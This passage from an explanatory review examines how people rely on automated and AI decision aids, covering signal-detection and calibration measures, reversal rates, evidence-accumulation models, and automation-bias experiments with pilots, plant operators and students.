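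Tatasciore and colleagues applied the same formulas to every final choice because their participants saw the advice from the start. Under this scoring, the operator accepts 71 of 80 pieces of correct advice and 14 of 20 pieces of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of 0.69 and a c of −0.87. Most of this apparently strong tendency to agree with the aid comes from the 60 trials on which the operator and the aid agreed anyway.

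Even the operator's first answers, given before any advice, have a d′ of 0.32 by this method. Without seeing the advice, anyone who is good at finding stuck valves will agree with it more often when it is correct than when it is wrong. Values of d′ from the two kinds of experiment are therefore not comparable.

A perfect record also makes d′ infinite. If the operator had kept all ten right answers, F would be zero and z(F) would be minus infinity. Tatasciore and colleagues replace a rate of zero with 0.5/n, where n is the number of trials. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, adds one half to each count and one to each total. The two corrections give similar d′ values here, 2.17 and 2.20. But a flawless record on 100 such trials would give about 3.1 by the first method, so a very high d′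 partly reflects the number of trials.

The best value of c depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* accordingly describes over-reliance as a criterion, or threshold for acceptance, that is too lenient for them. In the standard theory, the best bias for the 40 disagreements is

best c = (1/d′) × ln [(10 × cost of accepting wrong advice) / (30 × cost of rejecting right advice)],

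because the aid is wrong on 10 of those trials and right on 30. If the two mistakes cost the same, the best c is −1.41. The operator's −0.14 is then much too sceptical. If accepting wrong advice costs three times as much, the best c is 0 and the operator is close to ideal.

If both kinds of error count equally and sensitivity stays the same, the best possible bias would give the operator an expected score of about 80.5, barely above the score from always copying the aid. To do much better, the operator would have to get better at spotting bad advice.

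### What studies have measured

The review by Raees and Papangelis shows how unevenly researchers use these measures. Among its 22 studies, they counted:

| Measure | Studies using it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement rate | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 |
| Weight of advice | 1 |

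The review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these measures are probably more common in the field than in the studies it counted. Over-reliance gets more attention than under-reliance, which Raees and Papangelis regard as a gap. This imbalance could make a display that only discourages people from using the aid look like an improvement.

They also found three competing ways of sorting the outcomes. Ten studies compared the final answer with the advice, as in the 70% figure above. Another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues in excluding trials where the first answer already matched the advice. The remaining two labelled every combination of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the aid's influence was good or bad. Under that last scheme, the operator's 21 useful switches are "beneficial over-reliance", but most other researchers would call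 them appropriate reliance, so comparing studies by their labels alone can easily mislead.

The review's list of objective measures includes neither d′ nor c, and nothing on undoing an action, so reversals need definitions of their own.

### Measuring reversals

Suppose that the operator now acts on each final answer by isolating a valve, and that the plant's gauges respond. In 85 cases the action follows the advice, which is right in 71 of them and wrong in 14. The operator reverses 5 of the 14 wrong actions in time, and also reverses 3 of the 71 right ones. This gives two rates:

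reversal rate after failed advice = timely reversals of actions taken on wrong advice / all actions taken on wrong advice = 5/14 = 36%

reversal rate after sound advice = reversals of actions taken on right advice / all actions taken on right advice = 3/71 = 4%

If every timely reversal turns a bad outcome into a good one and every needless reversal does the opposite, the number of good outcomes rises from 77 to 77 + 5 − 3 = 79. The overall reversal rate, 8 in 85 actions, would not show that three of the eight reversals did harm.

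The signal-detection formulas also apply to reversals if a warranted reversal counts as a hit and a needless one as a false alarm. They give d′ = 1.36 and c = 1.05, where a positive c now means reluctance to reverse.

The definitions leave out the 15 trials on which the operator rejected the advice. On nine of those trials the operator's action was also wrong, and the operator could have corrected it by returning to the aid's recommendation. These reversals, which McGuirl and Sarter's measure would include, need to be counted separately.

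"In time" also needs a definition, preferably set before the researcher sees the data. In a simulated plant, the cutoff could be the last moment at which the right action would still keep the pressure within safe limits. A reversal after the cutoff is still a change of mind, and leaving it out altogether would make an operator who noticed the problem late look the same as one who never noticed.

The time taken is harder to measure than it sounds. Starting the clock at the action mixes the operator's delay with the plant's, because the gauges may take a while to show that anything is wrong. A better starting point is the first reading that could have revealed the failure:

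reversal time = moment of reversal − moment at which evidence of failure first became available.

The average time to reversal can rise even when the operator improves, because it excludes actions that the operator never reversed. Suppose that the five timely reversals took 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 seconds, an average of 6. A new alarm then leads the operator to reverse two more failing actions, after 12 and 14 seconds, both still in time. The average rises to 8 seconds. It is safer to report the share of all failing actions, including the unreversed ones, that the operator had reversed by each moment.

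### Measuring trust calibration

All the measures so far describe behaviour. The simplest measure of trust calibration is a subtraction:

calibration gap = estimated reliability − actual reliability.

If the operator thinks the valve aid is right 75% of the time, the gap is −5 points. The students in Skitka's study underestimated their aid by more, with a gap of about −12 points. Averaging across people can hide individual errors. If one person guesses 60% for the valve aid and another guesses 100%, their average gap is zero, although each is off by 20 points.

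Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, calculate a similar gap continuously while people use a chatbot. They subtract an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust, and count the gap as over-trust or under-trust only when it exceeds a threshold, which should be lower for riskier work. The valve operator would count as well calibrated with a threshold of 10 points, but as under-trusting with a threshold of 3.

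Both numbers in that subtraction are uncertain. The estimate of the system relies on an observer's judgements. The estimate of the user depends mainly on whether the user adopts the chatbot's output, with self-reported ratings carrying only about 15% of the weight, so a user who relied on the chatbot without trusting it would appear to trust it. Benk and Sokol see this as a wider problem, because researchers use counts of followed advice to measure both trust calibration and appropriate reliance, which are different concepts.

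A calibration curve needs more data, namely a rating for each piece of advice. Suppose that the operator says before each final answer how likely the aid is to be right, and only ever says 90% or 60%:

| Operator's rating | Pieces of advice | Number right | Actual share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 47 | 94% |
| 60% | 50 | 33 | 66% |

The curve plots the actual share against the rating, and if calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Expected calibration error is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases at each rating, which here is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 5 points. Maximum calibration error is the largest distance, here 6 points.

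Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, use these figures to check the confidence of a skin-cancer classifier, and the same calculation works for a person's ratings. They divided 50 images into ten confidence bands, an average of five per band. With five images, the share classified correctly can only change in steps of 20 percentage points, so even a perfectly calibrated source would usually show some error with so little data.

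Ratings can be well calibrated in this sense but useless for deciding which advice to doubt. Suppose the aid is right 80% of the time and a colleague rates every piece of its advice at 80%. The colleague's gap and calibration error are both zero, but the ratings are the same for good and bad advice. By contrast, the operator's ratings differ, averaging 78% when the aid is right and 65% when it is wrong.

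This can also be expressed as how often a randomly chosen piece of right advice has a higher rating than a randomly chosen piece of wrong advice, counting ties as half. The rate is 72% for the operator and 50%, which is chance, for the colleague, so the operator's trust is more useful despite its larger calibration error.

### Why frequent reversals do not prove good calibration

A high rate of reversal after failed advice can reflect a general tendency to reverse rather than well-calibrated trust. Suppose that a nervous operator follows the same 85 pieces of advice and reverses 10 of the 14 wrong actions, or 71%, which is twice the first operator's rate. The nervous operator catches more failures mainly by reversing more actions overall, including 20 of the 71 right ones, and ends with 77 + 10 − 20 = 67 good outcomes, compared with the first operator's 79. Sensitivity is also lower, with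 a d′ of 1.14 against 1.36.

Reporting both reversal rates exposes this pattern, but even good rates are not direct evidence about trust. Reversals depend at least as directly on what operators notice after acting as on what they thought of the advice beforehand. An operator who believes the aid is infallible may still reverse promptly when a pressure alarm sounds, while another who rates every piece of advice at 80% might reverse nothing because the relevant gauge is on another screen.

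To test whether calibration helps operators reverse failing actions, an experimenter could have them rate each piece of advice before acting, then make some actions fail with the same gauge readings each time. If operators reverse sooner when they had rated the advice lower, doubt probably helps them recognise the failure. The experiment would also need some sound actions with briefly alarming readings, to check that doubt does not make operators abandon those too.

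## How a choice changes before action

A good first choice helps a pilot more than a good correction, so it matters how advice changes a choice before the pilot acts. Advice can change an operator's choice while they are still deciding, or after they have decided but not yet acted. Psychologists have models for both cases, which describe what people choose and how long they take to choose it.

### Evidence building up to a threshold

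Evidence-accumulation models describe a quick choice as a race. Each option has a running total of evidence, the totals grow while the person looks at the problem, and the person picks whichever option reaches a threshold first. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026), in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, explain a simple version called the linear ballistic accumulator. For each option,

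finishing time = (threshold − starting point) / rate + non-decision time.

The rate is how fast evidence builds up, and it is higher when the evidence is clear. The threshold is how much evidence a person needs before choosing, and it reflects caution. Raising it makes answers slower but more accurate, because noise has less effect on a choice based on more evidence. Non-decision time is the time spent taking in the display and moving the hand. Rates and starting points vary randomly from one occasion to the next, so the same person can judge the same case differently on two days.

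Suppose an air traffic controller must judge whether two aircraft will pass too close to each other, and the correct answer is "conflict". Evidence for each answer starts at zero, and the controller chooses the first to reach the threshold of 100 units. Evidence for "conflict" grows at 50 units a second and evidence for "no conflict" at 40. Leaving out non-decision time, "conflict" reaches the threshold after 2.0 seconds and "no conflict" would take 2.5, so the controller answers correctly. If evidence for "no conflict" grows at 55 units a second on another occasion, it reaches the threshold after 1.8 seconds and the controller makes a mistake.

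Nobody can observe these totals directly. Researchers estimate the rates and thresholds that best reproduce a person's choices and response times together.

### How advice enters the race

*Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021) applied this model to advice. Twenty-four people, mostly students, had eight seconds to judge whether each pair of simulated aircraft would come within five nautical miles of each other. Each person made 2,400 judgements, half of them with an aid that was right 90% of the time. The advice appeared next to the aircraft from the start, so there were no switches to record.

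In the model, advice can affect the race in two ways. Excitation speeds up the total for the option that the aid recommends. Inhibition slows down the total for the other option. The table adds each effect to the example above, with a strength of 15 units a second:

| | "Conflict" finishes | "No conflict" finishes | Controller's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | Right, after 2.0 s |
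| Right advice, excitation | 1.5 s | 2.5 s | Right, after 1.5 s |
| Right advice, inhibition | 2.0 s | 4.0 s | Right, after 2.0 s |
| Wrong advice, excitation | 2.0 s | 1.8 s | Wrong, after 1.8 s |
| Wrong advice, inhibition | 2.9 s | 2.5 s | Wrong, after 2.5 s |

Exciting the recommended option or inhibiting the alternative can help when the advice is right and mislead when it is wrong. But strong enough excitation could bring the recommended option to the decision threshold before the controller has looked at the aircraft. Inhibition cannot do this because it only holds back the alternative, so the recommended option still needs evidence from the display.

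The two effects also lead to different response times when someone resists wrong advice. If the conflict were unusually clear, with a rate of 60, an unaided controller would spot it after 1.7 seconds. Excitation of the wrong option would leave that time unchanged, and "conflict" would still narrowly win. Inhibition would cut the rate to 45 and delay the same correct answer to 2.2 seconds.

The results looked much more like inhibition. The unaided figures below come from matched trials without advice, and the times are for correct answers only.

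| | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy with advice | Time unaided | Time with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 89% | 94% | 2.03 s | 2.08 s |
| Advice wrong | 89% | 73% | 2.02 s | 2.48 s |

Correct advice made people more accurate but no faster. People who correctly overrode wrong advice took almost half a second longer than they would have without the advice. When Strickland and colleagues fitted the model, they found both excitation and inhibition, but the estimates of inhibition were about 10 to 13 standard deviations from zero, while those of excitation were only 2 to 3. Thresholds barely changed, so the aid did not make people noticeably more or less cautious.

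With an aid that is right 90% of the time, these figures give an overall accuracy of about 92%, slightly better than the person or the aid alone. However, the people who gained most from right advice also tended to lose most from wrong advice (a correlation of 0.79), as one would expect if the same mechanism produces both effects.

Participants in the experiment had reason to be wary of the aid. Accepting wrong advice reduced their bonus by nine times as much as rejecting right advice. They did not know the exact ratio, but the instructions warned them that the penalty was much larger. The aid was also no better at the task than they were. *Automated decision aids* (2023) describes a later experiment with aids that were right 75% or 95% of the time. People mostly used the 75% aid as an advisor, without counting its advice directly as evidence. They did count the 95% aid's advice directly,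 which is called excitation, and those who did so more also reported more trust. People again took longer to answer correctly when the advice was wrong than when they had no aid.

A newer dataset supports inhibition less clearly. In their 2026 guide, Strickland and colleagues fitted a simplified model to an experiment in which people also had to watch for particular aircraft call signs in some blocks of trials. Inhibition was strong in those blocks. In the other blocks, one test found inhibition, but the Bayes factor was almost exactly 1, meaning that the data favoured neither its presence nor its absence. Removing both effects of advice made the model fit much worse, so advice clearly changed how evidence built up, but the balance between the two effects seems to depend on the aid and the situation.

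If inhibition works the same way in a cockpit, a wrong announcement of "tail icing likely" would delay even a pilot who ends up rejecting it. In the model, the delay also grows with the length of the judgement. If wrong advice cuts the rate for the right answer by a fifth, reaching the threshold takes a quarter longer, which adds half a second to a 2-second judgement and five seconds to a 20-second one. Researchers developed the model for choices that take a few seconds, so applying it to a longer diagnosis is a guess.

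### Evidence that arrives after the choice

In the simple race, the choice is final once an option reaches the threshold. *Changes of mind in decision-making* (Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues, 2009) extended this kind of model to explain why people sometimes change their minds straight afterwards. Three people watched a cloud of flickering dots, decided whether it was drifting left or right, and moved a handle to a target on that side. The dots vanished as soon as they began to move, but on some trials they started towards one target and then swerved to the other. Most of these swerves corrected a mistake.

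People could improve on their first choice without seeing anything more. Resulaj and colleagues propose that this was possible because the first choice did not use everything people had already seen. The brain needs time to process what the eyes take in and to start the hand moving, about 300 to 400 milliseconds in this task. The last 300 to 400 milliseconds of dots therefore came too late to affect the first choice, but the brain could still process them.

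The model uses a single running total because evidence for right counts against left. The total starts near zero, and the person chooses right if it reaches an upper threshold or left if it reaches a lower one. After the choice, the total keeps changing as the late evidence comes in. If it crosses a second threshold on the opposite side of zero before an internal deadline, the hand swerves toward the other option. Otherwise, the first choice stands.

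Random fluctuations in the dots' motion supported this account. Resulaj and colleagues checked which direction the motion favoured at each moment. Early fluctuations favoured the first choice. When people changed their minds, the fluctuations just before the hand moved tended to favour the final choice.

Late evidence can also change how confident people are in a choice. In *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues (2016) had four people report a direction and their confidence in it with one movement, by reaching for either a safe target or one with higher stakes. The participants changed direction, confidence or both on 2.0% to 8.8% of trials, and changed confidence more often than direction. All four favoured their initial choice, needing more contrary evidence to change direction than would have made the other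 direction more likely.

Part of this reluctance may come from the effort of changing. In *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making*, Burk, Ingram and colleagues (2014) moved the two targets further apart, so a swerve took a longer movement. Three of their four participants then changed their minds less often, although their first choices were about as fast and accurate as before. A force that resisted the swerve had no clear effect, perhaps because it was too weak.

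None of these experiments involved advice, and the hand was already moving when people changed their minds, so the changes fall somewhere between a switch and a reversal. The same reasoning can still apply to a switch if the advice counts as late evidence. Suppose that a pilot is 80% sure that the wing is stalling, and that an aid then reports the tail. If the aid's errors are unrelated to the pilot's, the evidence combines by adding log-odds, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the wing:

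- With an aid that is right 70% of the time, ln(80/20) − ln(70/30) = 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54, which leaves the pilot 63% sure of the wing.
- With an aid that is right 90% of the time, 1.39 − ln(90/10) = 1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81, which leaves the pilot only 31% sure of the wing.

A pilot who picks the more likely answer would keep the initial wing diagnosis in the 70% case and switch in the 90% case. But if the second threshold is at −1 instead of zero, the pilot would keep that diagnosis in both cases, even though it is more likely wrong than right in the 90% case.

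The dot experiments suggest that people who must answer fast can still revise a hasty first choice. Two participants whom Resulaj and colleagues told to slow down made more accurate first choices and changed their minds less often. Starting to move early and correcting the movement on the way can make sense if the correction is easy. But such corrections use only evidence from the last fraction of a second, and they work only while the action can still be changed. A pilot who has misread the situation for ten seconds needs new information to find the mistake.

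These changes also have causes other than haste. In *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020) found changes of mind that late evidence could not explain, mostly after unusually slow first responses. They take this as a sign of a separate mechanism. Frequent changes of mind could therefore mean that an operator is answering too fast, or that the case is hard and the operator was unsure from the start.

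### Answering before or after seeing the advice

The same advice should have less influence if it appears after the person has answered than if it appears with the problem. Advice shown with the problem can affect the totals from the start, while later advice has to counteract a total that has already reached a threshold.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) summarise three earlier comparisons in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* Fogliato and colleagues found that people who answered before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it. Green and Chen found that people and the AI performed better together when the person answered first. Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of making people think before accepting advice, including having them answer first. The three methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them less.

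Reducing an aid's influence helps only if people mostly resist its bad advice. Suppose the aid is right in three out of four disagreements, and answering first makes people less willing to switch by the same amount whether it is right or wrong. They would then miss three useful corrections for every harmful switch they avoided.

How well a first answer protects people from wrong advice depends on the evidence behind it. In the skin-cancer experiment by Cao and colleagues, 50 people without medical training classified images as benign or cancerous, saw the AI's answer and then answered again. Their first answers were right only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. When the AI contradicted a correct first answer, they abandoned it in 46 of 86 cases. Many of those first answers were probably close to guesses, so people had little evidence for keeping them.

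When the AI agreed with them, people changed their answer in only 6 of 375 cases, and their confidence rose by an average of 14 points out of 100. An aid that repeats a person's mistake therefore makes the mistake harder to correct. When the AI disagreed and people kept their answer anyway, their confidence fell. Van den Berg and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the dots, where contrary evidence often lowered confidence without changing the choice.

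### When the AI disagreed with 283 people

Spillner and colleagues studied switching in more detail by asking 283 people online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each person made 15 predictions from data such as grades and debts, saw the AI's prediction after each one, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

When the AI disagreed with their first choice, people switched 42.9% of the time. They switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong, so they had a limited ability to tell good advice from bad. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, just below the 73% they would have scored by always copying the AI.

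Some people saw only the AI's prediction. Others also saw which data had influenced it, as highlighting in the table of data, as a bar chart or as text. Compared with no explanation:

| Format | Time on the final answer | Odds of switching | 95% confidence interval for the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | 1.9 times | 1.5 times | 0.6 to 3.4 |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times | 4.9 times | 1.2 to 20.7 |
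| Text | 4.0 times | 6.5 times | 2.0 to 21.7 |

These figures are odds ratios, so a value of 6.5 would raise a 36% chance of switching without an explanation to about 79%. The confidence intervals are very wide. Spillner and colleagues also tested the bar chart and text in a later round, with a different AI that they had limited to the same accuracy, so some of the apparent effect of format could come from that change.

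Text explanations made people switch more often, but didn't make them better at judging when to switch. Among people with no experience of AI, those who saw text switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Among people with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. Many participants can't have weighed the explanations closely. In one case the researchers hid an instruction inside the explanation, and 87% of those who saw it failed to follow it. But the AI agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, which gave them little reason to read on. People spent only about half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with them.

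Explanations seem to have a similar effect when advice comes first. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people saw an AI's prediction before giving their own answer. Written explanations made people follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, and accuracy did not measurably change. Having people answer first may reduce the influence of advice overall, but a fluent explanation can still persuade them of something false.

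The longer people had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to switch. Spillner and colleagues report that the odds of switching fell by 18% with each doubling of that time, but their other conversions imply that they used natural logarithms, in which case the drop would be about 13%. They suggest that people become attached to an answer they have thought about at length.

People held on more firmly to slow first answers, even though these were no more accurate than fast ones. First answers that took more than 20 seconds were right 64.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for those that took less than two seconds. This fits the idea of attachment, since the usual good reason to keep a slow answer, that the extra thought had improved it, doesn't seem to apply. Under a simple race model, we might expect the opposite pattern, because weak evidence takes longer to reach the threshold,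 so slow answers should often be less certain and easier to overturn.

But the researchers only recorded how long people took and did not assign the times. Cautious people may both think for longer and distrust AI more, in which case the extra thinking would not be why they kept their answers. Some students' records may also have given people more material for an argument, right or wrong, which would take time to build and leave them more convinced. The statistical model allowed for some people switching more readily than others and some cases prompting more switches, but it cannot rule out these explanations. An experiment to test whether longer thought itself makes people keep their answers would have to randomly assign how long each person spends, for instance with a deadline or a minimum wait.

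## Noticing that an action taken on advice is failing

Acting on advice produces new evidence about whether the advice was right. After a pilot pulls the nose up, the shaking either dies down or gets worse, and after a plant operator closes a valve, the pressure either recovers or keeps falling. But bad signs can also appear after a correct action that has not yet had time to work. Whether to reverse therefore depends on how likely it is, given those signs, that the advice was wrong, and on how much harm would come from reversing a correct action or continuing a wrong one.

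### How strongly a bad sign counts against the advice

Suppose a pilot has acted on a report of tail ice and the shaking then gets stronger. Suppose also that the shaking gets stronger in 80% of cases where the report was wrong and in 20% of cases where it was right. The table applies these rates to 1,000 episodes with a mediocre aid and 1,000 with an excellent one.

| | Aid right 70% of the time | Aid right 99% of the time |
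|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice, then stronger shaking | 240 | 8 |
| Right advice, then stronger shaking | 140 | 198 |
| Chance that the advice was wrong, given stronger shaking | 240/380 = 63% | 8/206 = 4% |

The excellent aid gives so little wrong advice that nearly all the episodes of stronger shaking follow right advice.

A quicker way to get the same answer is to multiply the odds that the advice was wrong by 80/20, or 4. For the mediocre aid, odds of 30 to 70 become 120 to 70. Each further sign of the same strength multiplies the odds by 4 if it is independent of the others. With the excellent aid, an error becomes more likely than not only after four independent signs (256 to 99, or 72%). But signs in a cockpit are rarely independent. Turbulence can cause both shaking and a drop in airspeed, in which case the two signs together give little more evidence of an error than one.

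Trust calibration affects reversal because a pilot's trust in the aid sets the starting odds that its advice is right. A pilot who believes that the mediocre aid is right 99% of the time will put the chance that the advice is wrong at 4% when it is 63%, and will probably carry on. A pilot who thinks the excellent aid is right only 70% of the time will make the opposite mistake and abandon good advice.

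A pilot who knows only the aid's average reliability can misjudge the chance that a particular message was wrong. Suppose half of the mediocre aid's messages come with high system confidence and are right 90% of the time, while the other half come with low confidence and are right 50% of the time, so the average is still 70%. After stronger shaking, the chance of an error is 31% for a high-confidence message and 80% for a low-confidence one, but a pilot who knows only the average would put both at 63%. This may partly explain why pilots in the icing experiment who saw the aid's confidence were more ready to reverse a failing response.

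### How costs set the threshold

Even a 4% chance of error can justify a reversal if reversing costs little and carrying on could be disastrous. Let p be the chance that the advice was wrong, C the loss from reversing a sound action, and G the gain from reversing a bad one. Reversing is better on average when

p × G > (1 − p) × C,

which is the same as

p > C / (C + G).

If C and G are equal, the threshold is 50%. A pilot choosing between two opposite stall recoveries may be in roughly this situation, since either mistake could be fatal. If a plant operator can reopen a valve with almost no harm, and this might prevent damage 49 times as large, the threshold falls to 2%. A single bad sign is then enough, even with the excellent aid.

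G counts only the harm that a reversal can still prevent, so it shrinks as the pilot loses height. If C stays at 50 units while G drops from 90 to 20, the threshold rises from 36% to 71%. A pilot who is 63% sure that the advice was wrong should therefore reverse at the early stage but not at the later one, so waiting for better evidence can remove the benefit of acting on it. In practice C usually changes as well, and a pilot with two bad options should look for another one, which the formula leaves out.

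The rule also helps to distinguish bad judgement from bad luck. With the excellent aid, and when the two possible errors are equally serious, a pilot who carries on after one bad sign has made the right decision, although about one such decision in 25 will turn out badly. An investigator who sees only the accidents could easily mistake these decisions for stubbornness.

Günzler and Manzey, in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, describe evidence that people who can check the data behind an alarm will accept a little uncertainty when they go along with the alarm, but not when they go against it. They consider two explanations, perceived risk and a general bias towards doing what the alarm calls for. The asymmetry would be justified if ignoring a true alarm does more harm than responding to a false one. If the same habit carries over to reversals,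 someone who has acted on an alarm may want near-certainty before undoing the action, even when wrongly undoing it and wrongly continuing would be equally harmful.

### Fixation and plan continuation

Véronique De Keyser and David Woods, who studied how people handle emergencies in complex systems, used the term "fixation error" for failing to revise one's assessment of a situation as contrary evidence comes in. They described some operators who hold on to one explanation and reinterpret whatever doesn't fit, others who jump between explanations without ever considering the right one, and others who believe that nothing is wrong.

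An operator can become fixated without doing anything obviously unreasonable. Suppose four independent signs appear one after another, each four times more likely if the advice was wrong than if it was right. Together they should multiply the odds of an error by 256. But an operator who attributes the first to a faulty sensor, the second to turbulence, and so on, treats each sign as uninformative and leaves the odds unchanged. Any one of these explanations might be plausible, but it is much less plausible that all four are true, and the operator never has to consider them together.

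Aviation researchers call a similar failure "plan continuation error", in which pilots stick to a flight plan despite information that should make them change it. This can happen without automated advice. Parmar (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions (FRREED)*, summarises several studies of it. In simulated flights, Muthard and Wickens found that when hazards appeared, pilots failed to revise their plan about a third of the time, and that those who monitored the airspace poorly were the most likely to fail.

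In a simulation by Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare, pilots who met worsening weather early in the flight were more optimistic about it and flew on for longer before diverting than those who met it late. The pilots seem to have misjudged the weather. The result is evidence against the common explanation that pilots press on because they have already put so much into the flight. If that were the main reason, those who met the weather late should have been more reluctant to turn back. More experienced pilots diverted sooner.

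Pilots who check their plan may still be looking at old information. The rain radar picture in many small aircraft takes five to seven minutes to reach the cockpit and updates every five to seven minutes, so it can be 14 minutes old. Parmar notes that pilots typically treat it as current. Higher resolution does not necessarily help. When Beringer and Ball gave some pilots high-resolution images, those pilots were more likely to continue into bad weather because they believed they could find a way around or between the storms.

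### Following an aid against accurate instruments

Alexander (1998) observed in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* that most flight safety efforts had gone into preventing errors and fewer into helping people detect them in time. Experiments on wrong advice also tend to end when the participant follows it, but they show how people treat the contrary evidence they would need to reverse their decision.

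In the flight task that Skitka ran with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students followed about two-thirds of the aid's false directives, although they knew that their instruments were always accurate. When a gauge contradicted the aid, the aid was certainly wrong, so weighing the consequences of different errors could not justify following it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the results as a warning about modern cockpits, although the volunteers were students using a basic simulator.

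In a questionnaire, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map followed more of its false directives (a correlation of 0.66). Those who thought the aid gave false directives more often followed fewer of them (−0.44). Skitka interprets the negative correlation the other way round, as a sign that the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and finds the overall picture somewhat contradictory. If the table of results is labelled correctly, the two findings are consistent, because the students who thought the aid erred more often also caught more of its errors. But they may have thought false directives were more common because they had spotted more of them.

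A second experiment tested some remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. They followed an average of 3.25 out of six false directives. Having a partner made no measurable difference, perhaps because the partners also had multiplication problems to solve. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive made no measurable difference either. The instructions that students received beforehand mattered more:

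| Instructions | Average number of false directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the instruments | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, with an explanation of the errors that people make with such aids | 2.59 |

Only the group that received the explanation did significantly better than the others, and even they followed more than 40% of the false directives.

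The person who pressed the buttons in these two experiments also worked the joystick, which may have left too little attention for the gauges. However, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found similar behaviour in a task without a joystick. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe medicines for invented patients, with alerts that were sometimes wrong. Each alert linked to a standard drug reference, and the researchers told the students to check the alert against the reference and believe the reference if the two disagreed. When a false alert warned against a safe medicine, students left that medicine out in 64% of cases. Without alerts, they left out the safe comparison medicines in only 7% of cases. Interruptions and more complicated cases had no clear effect.

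The cost rule can justify caution about a dangerous drug, but only for doubts that remain after a person has checked what they can. Leaving out a medicine may have seemed cautious to the students in this experiment, but they could have resolved most of the doubt by opening the reference.

### Checking the data and still missing the contradiction

People may make these errors because they do not look at the contrary evidence. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) tested this explanation with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. After a training session, 56 engineering students had to diagnose faults such as a blocked valve and order the right repair. An aid suggested a diagnosis to 42 of them, and the other 14 worked without it. Students had to click on a gauge to see its reading, which stayed visible for ten seconds.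 The computer logged every click, so the log showed whether a student had opened all the readings needed to expose a wrong diagnosis.

The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, even though the researchers had warned them to check. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Eleven of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to check it, so skipped checks don't fully explain the errors.

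Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis. Those who missed it kept their usual pace, which suggests they did not notice the mismatch. The two groups had worked at similar speeds while the aid was right, so their earlier timing would not have predicted who would miss the error.

The aid came in three versions, each used by 14 students. Six students followed the wrong diagnosis when the aid gave only a diagnosis, seven when it also listed the actions to take, and five when it also carried out those actions once the student agreed. Unlike the icing experiment, this one provides no evidence that recommending an action makes wrong advice more harmful, but the groups were so small that it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

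In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each of 88 new students had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Eleven had accepted it:

| What the student had done | Number of students |
|---|---|
| Not opened all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Opened them all but could not report them correctly | 4 |
| Opened them all, reported them correctly and accepted the diagnosis anyway | 1 |

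Of the four students who misreported the readings, three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Manzey and colleagues describe this as "looking-but-not-seeing". These students may instead have seen the low flow but misremembered it after accepting the diagnosis. Only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling the readings, but spotting an error probably makes a reading easier to remember.

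Only one of the 11 students knowingly set the evidence aside, and he could not clearly explain why. If this is typical, contrary evidence has to stand out from what people expect to see. Making it available or requiring people to open it will often not be enough. Inattentive checking could also make a later reversal less likely, since someone who believes the nitrogen flow was normal has little reason to look at it again.

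Having seen the aid fail made students much less likely to follow a later wrong diagnosis. Of the 44 who had met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, two followed the later one, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. Whether the aid had been right five or 20 times in between made no significant difference. But the earlier failure may have to be of the same type. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had some of their 24 participants practise with an aid that missed faults instead of misdiagnosing them. These participants became better at noticing missed faults, but they followed wrong diagnoses as often as those who had only heard that failures might occur.

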